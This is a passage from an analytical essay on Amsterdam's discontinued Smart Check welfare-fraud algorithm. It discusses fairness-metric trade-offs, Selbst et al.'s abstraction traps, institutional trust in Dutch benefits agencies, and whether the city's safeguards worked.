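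The first model's figures can be used to show this. Take 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with the same base rates as before. The first model flagged 346 of the Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of the non-Dutch ones, 177 of them wrongly. Suppose a better model flags 340 and 480, with 100 and 130 wrong flags. The gaps between the groups, in percentage points, would be:

| Measure | First model | Better model |
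|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 6.3 | 2.3 |

All four gaps are smaller because the better model makes fewer mistakes. Reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants, so it is more likely to improve one measure at the expense of another. This happened in Amsterdam, where the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Helping foreign applicants did not have to hurt parents, either. The city might have avoided this by including parenthood in its tests.

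### Five abstraction traps

Some critics think better engineering would not have saved the project. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five "abstraction traps", mistakes designers make when they treat fairness as a property of a model separate from its social setting. Each trap has a plausible counterpart in the Amsterdam project.

| Trap | Mistake | Amsterdam |
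|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving part of the social system out of the analysis | The fairness measure counted every wrong flag equally, whether it led to a request for documents or a home visit |
| Portability | Assuming that what works in one setting will work in another | The city trained the model on people it had already investigated and used it on everyone who applied |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness | Equal false positive shares would not answer the objection that the screening violated recipients' rights |
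| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of people around it | Staff might defer to the model, a risk the city tried to reduce with instructions and training |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution is a technical one | Recipients' advocates wanted help with living costs and less paperwork |

The portability trap comes closest to explaining the technical failure, because it covers the mismatch between the training data and the applicants. The other traps mostly explain why people would have objected even to an accurate model. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That would also be a technical solution, so his complaint is mainly that the city chose the wrong problem.

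The traps are less useful for predicting which projects will fail. A critic could have filled in the same table if the pilot had succeeded, and most of the entries also apply to screening by caseworkers. The traps are most useful early in a project, as questions that can change a requirement. For example, considering the framing trap could have led the city to set a limit on the number of unnecessary home visits in each group.

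### When trust depends on the institution

Suppose two cities use the same model and make the same errors. One publishes its results, corrects mistakes within a week and stops using the model if a group suffers. The other keeps its tests secret and makes people repay money while they appeal. A welfare applicant has much better reason to rely on the first city. On this view, trustworthiness depends on institutions as well as on the model's measured properties. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) similarly considers a purely technical approach to fairness insufficient, and recommends involving a range of people to protect the public interest.

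Since 2022, the Dutch national benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them personal help. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the office still uses the algorithm and has not entered it in the public register. In 2025, the national audit office found that staff who look for benefit abuse could read the notes from its conversations with these parents. Parents deciding whether to accept help need to know who can read the notes, and measuring the model's accuracy does not provide that information.

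Systems engineering already covers part of this. Engineers can write and test a requirement that fraud investigators must not have access to the notes, and they can measure how long the city takes to correct a mistake. It is harder to test in advance whether an institution will act on bad news. The board of UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, had an internal analysis from December 2025 showing that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The public learned of it from journalists the following October (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*).

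Amsterdam's own record is mixed. It answered the journalists' request for documents immediately, which they had not expected. But in January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council, the formal body through which welfare recipients had opposed the project. The published decision cites an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). It promises a new system and, in the meantime, consultation with organisations that represent recipients.

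In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam acknowledges that discrimination and racism occur in the municipal organisation. The letter's complaint figures also show how hard it can be to measure an institution's conduct. The work and income department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject description, but the department does not sort complaints about treatment any further, and people who fear for their benefits may not complain.

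### Whether the safeguards worked

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Amsterdam followed all the advice on responsible AI and still failed. The cancellation can also be read as a success for the safeguards, which would be of little use if they could never stop a project. The city tested the system on a limited number of people, kept humans in charge of the final decisions, found a possible problem and stopped before the system could affect many more applicants. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is little compared with the damage from the childcare scandal.

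Much supports this reading, but the city did not follow all the advice. It overruled the people the system would affect and ran a pilot too small to answer its main question. The city's condition for continuing was also impossible to meet. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No finite test can provide that certainty for a model or for a caseworker. If the city had set a tolerance in advance, such as a maximum difference in false positive shares, the pilot could have produced a pass, a fail or a clear need for more data.

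Some critics would not accept any tolerance. In November 2023, De Zwart advised ending the project because he thought it unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on all risk profiling by public authorities (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

Unequal treatment did not end when the city stopped using the algorithm. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. The draft letter lists the city's precautions against bias in handling applications, including a second person who checks each decision and optional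 staff training. The city also avoids asking about or recording applicants' religion and origin, which makes some kinds of discrimination harder to detect. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
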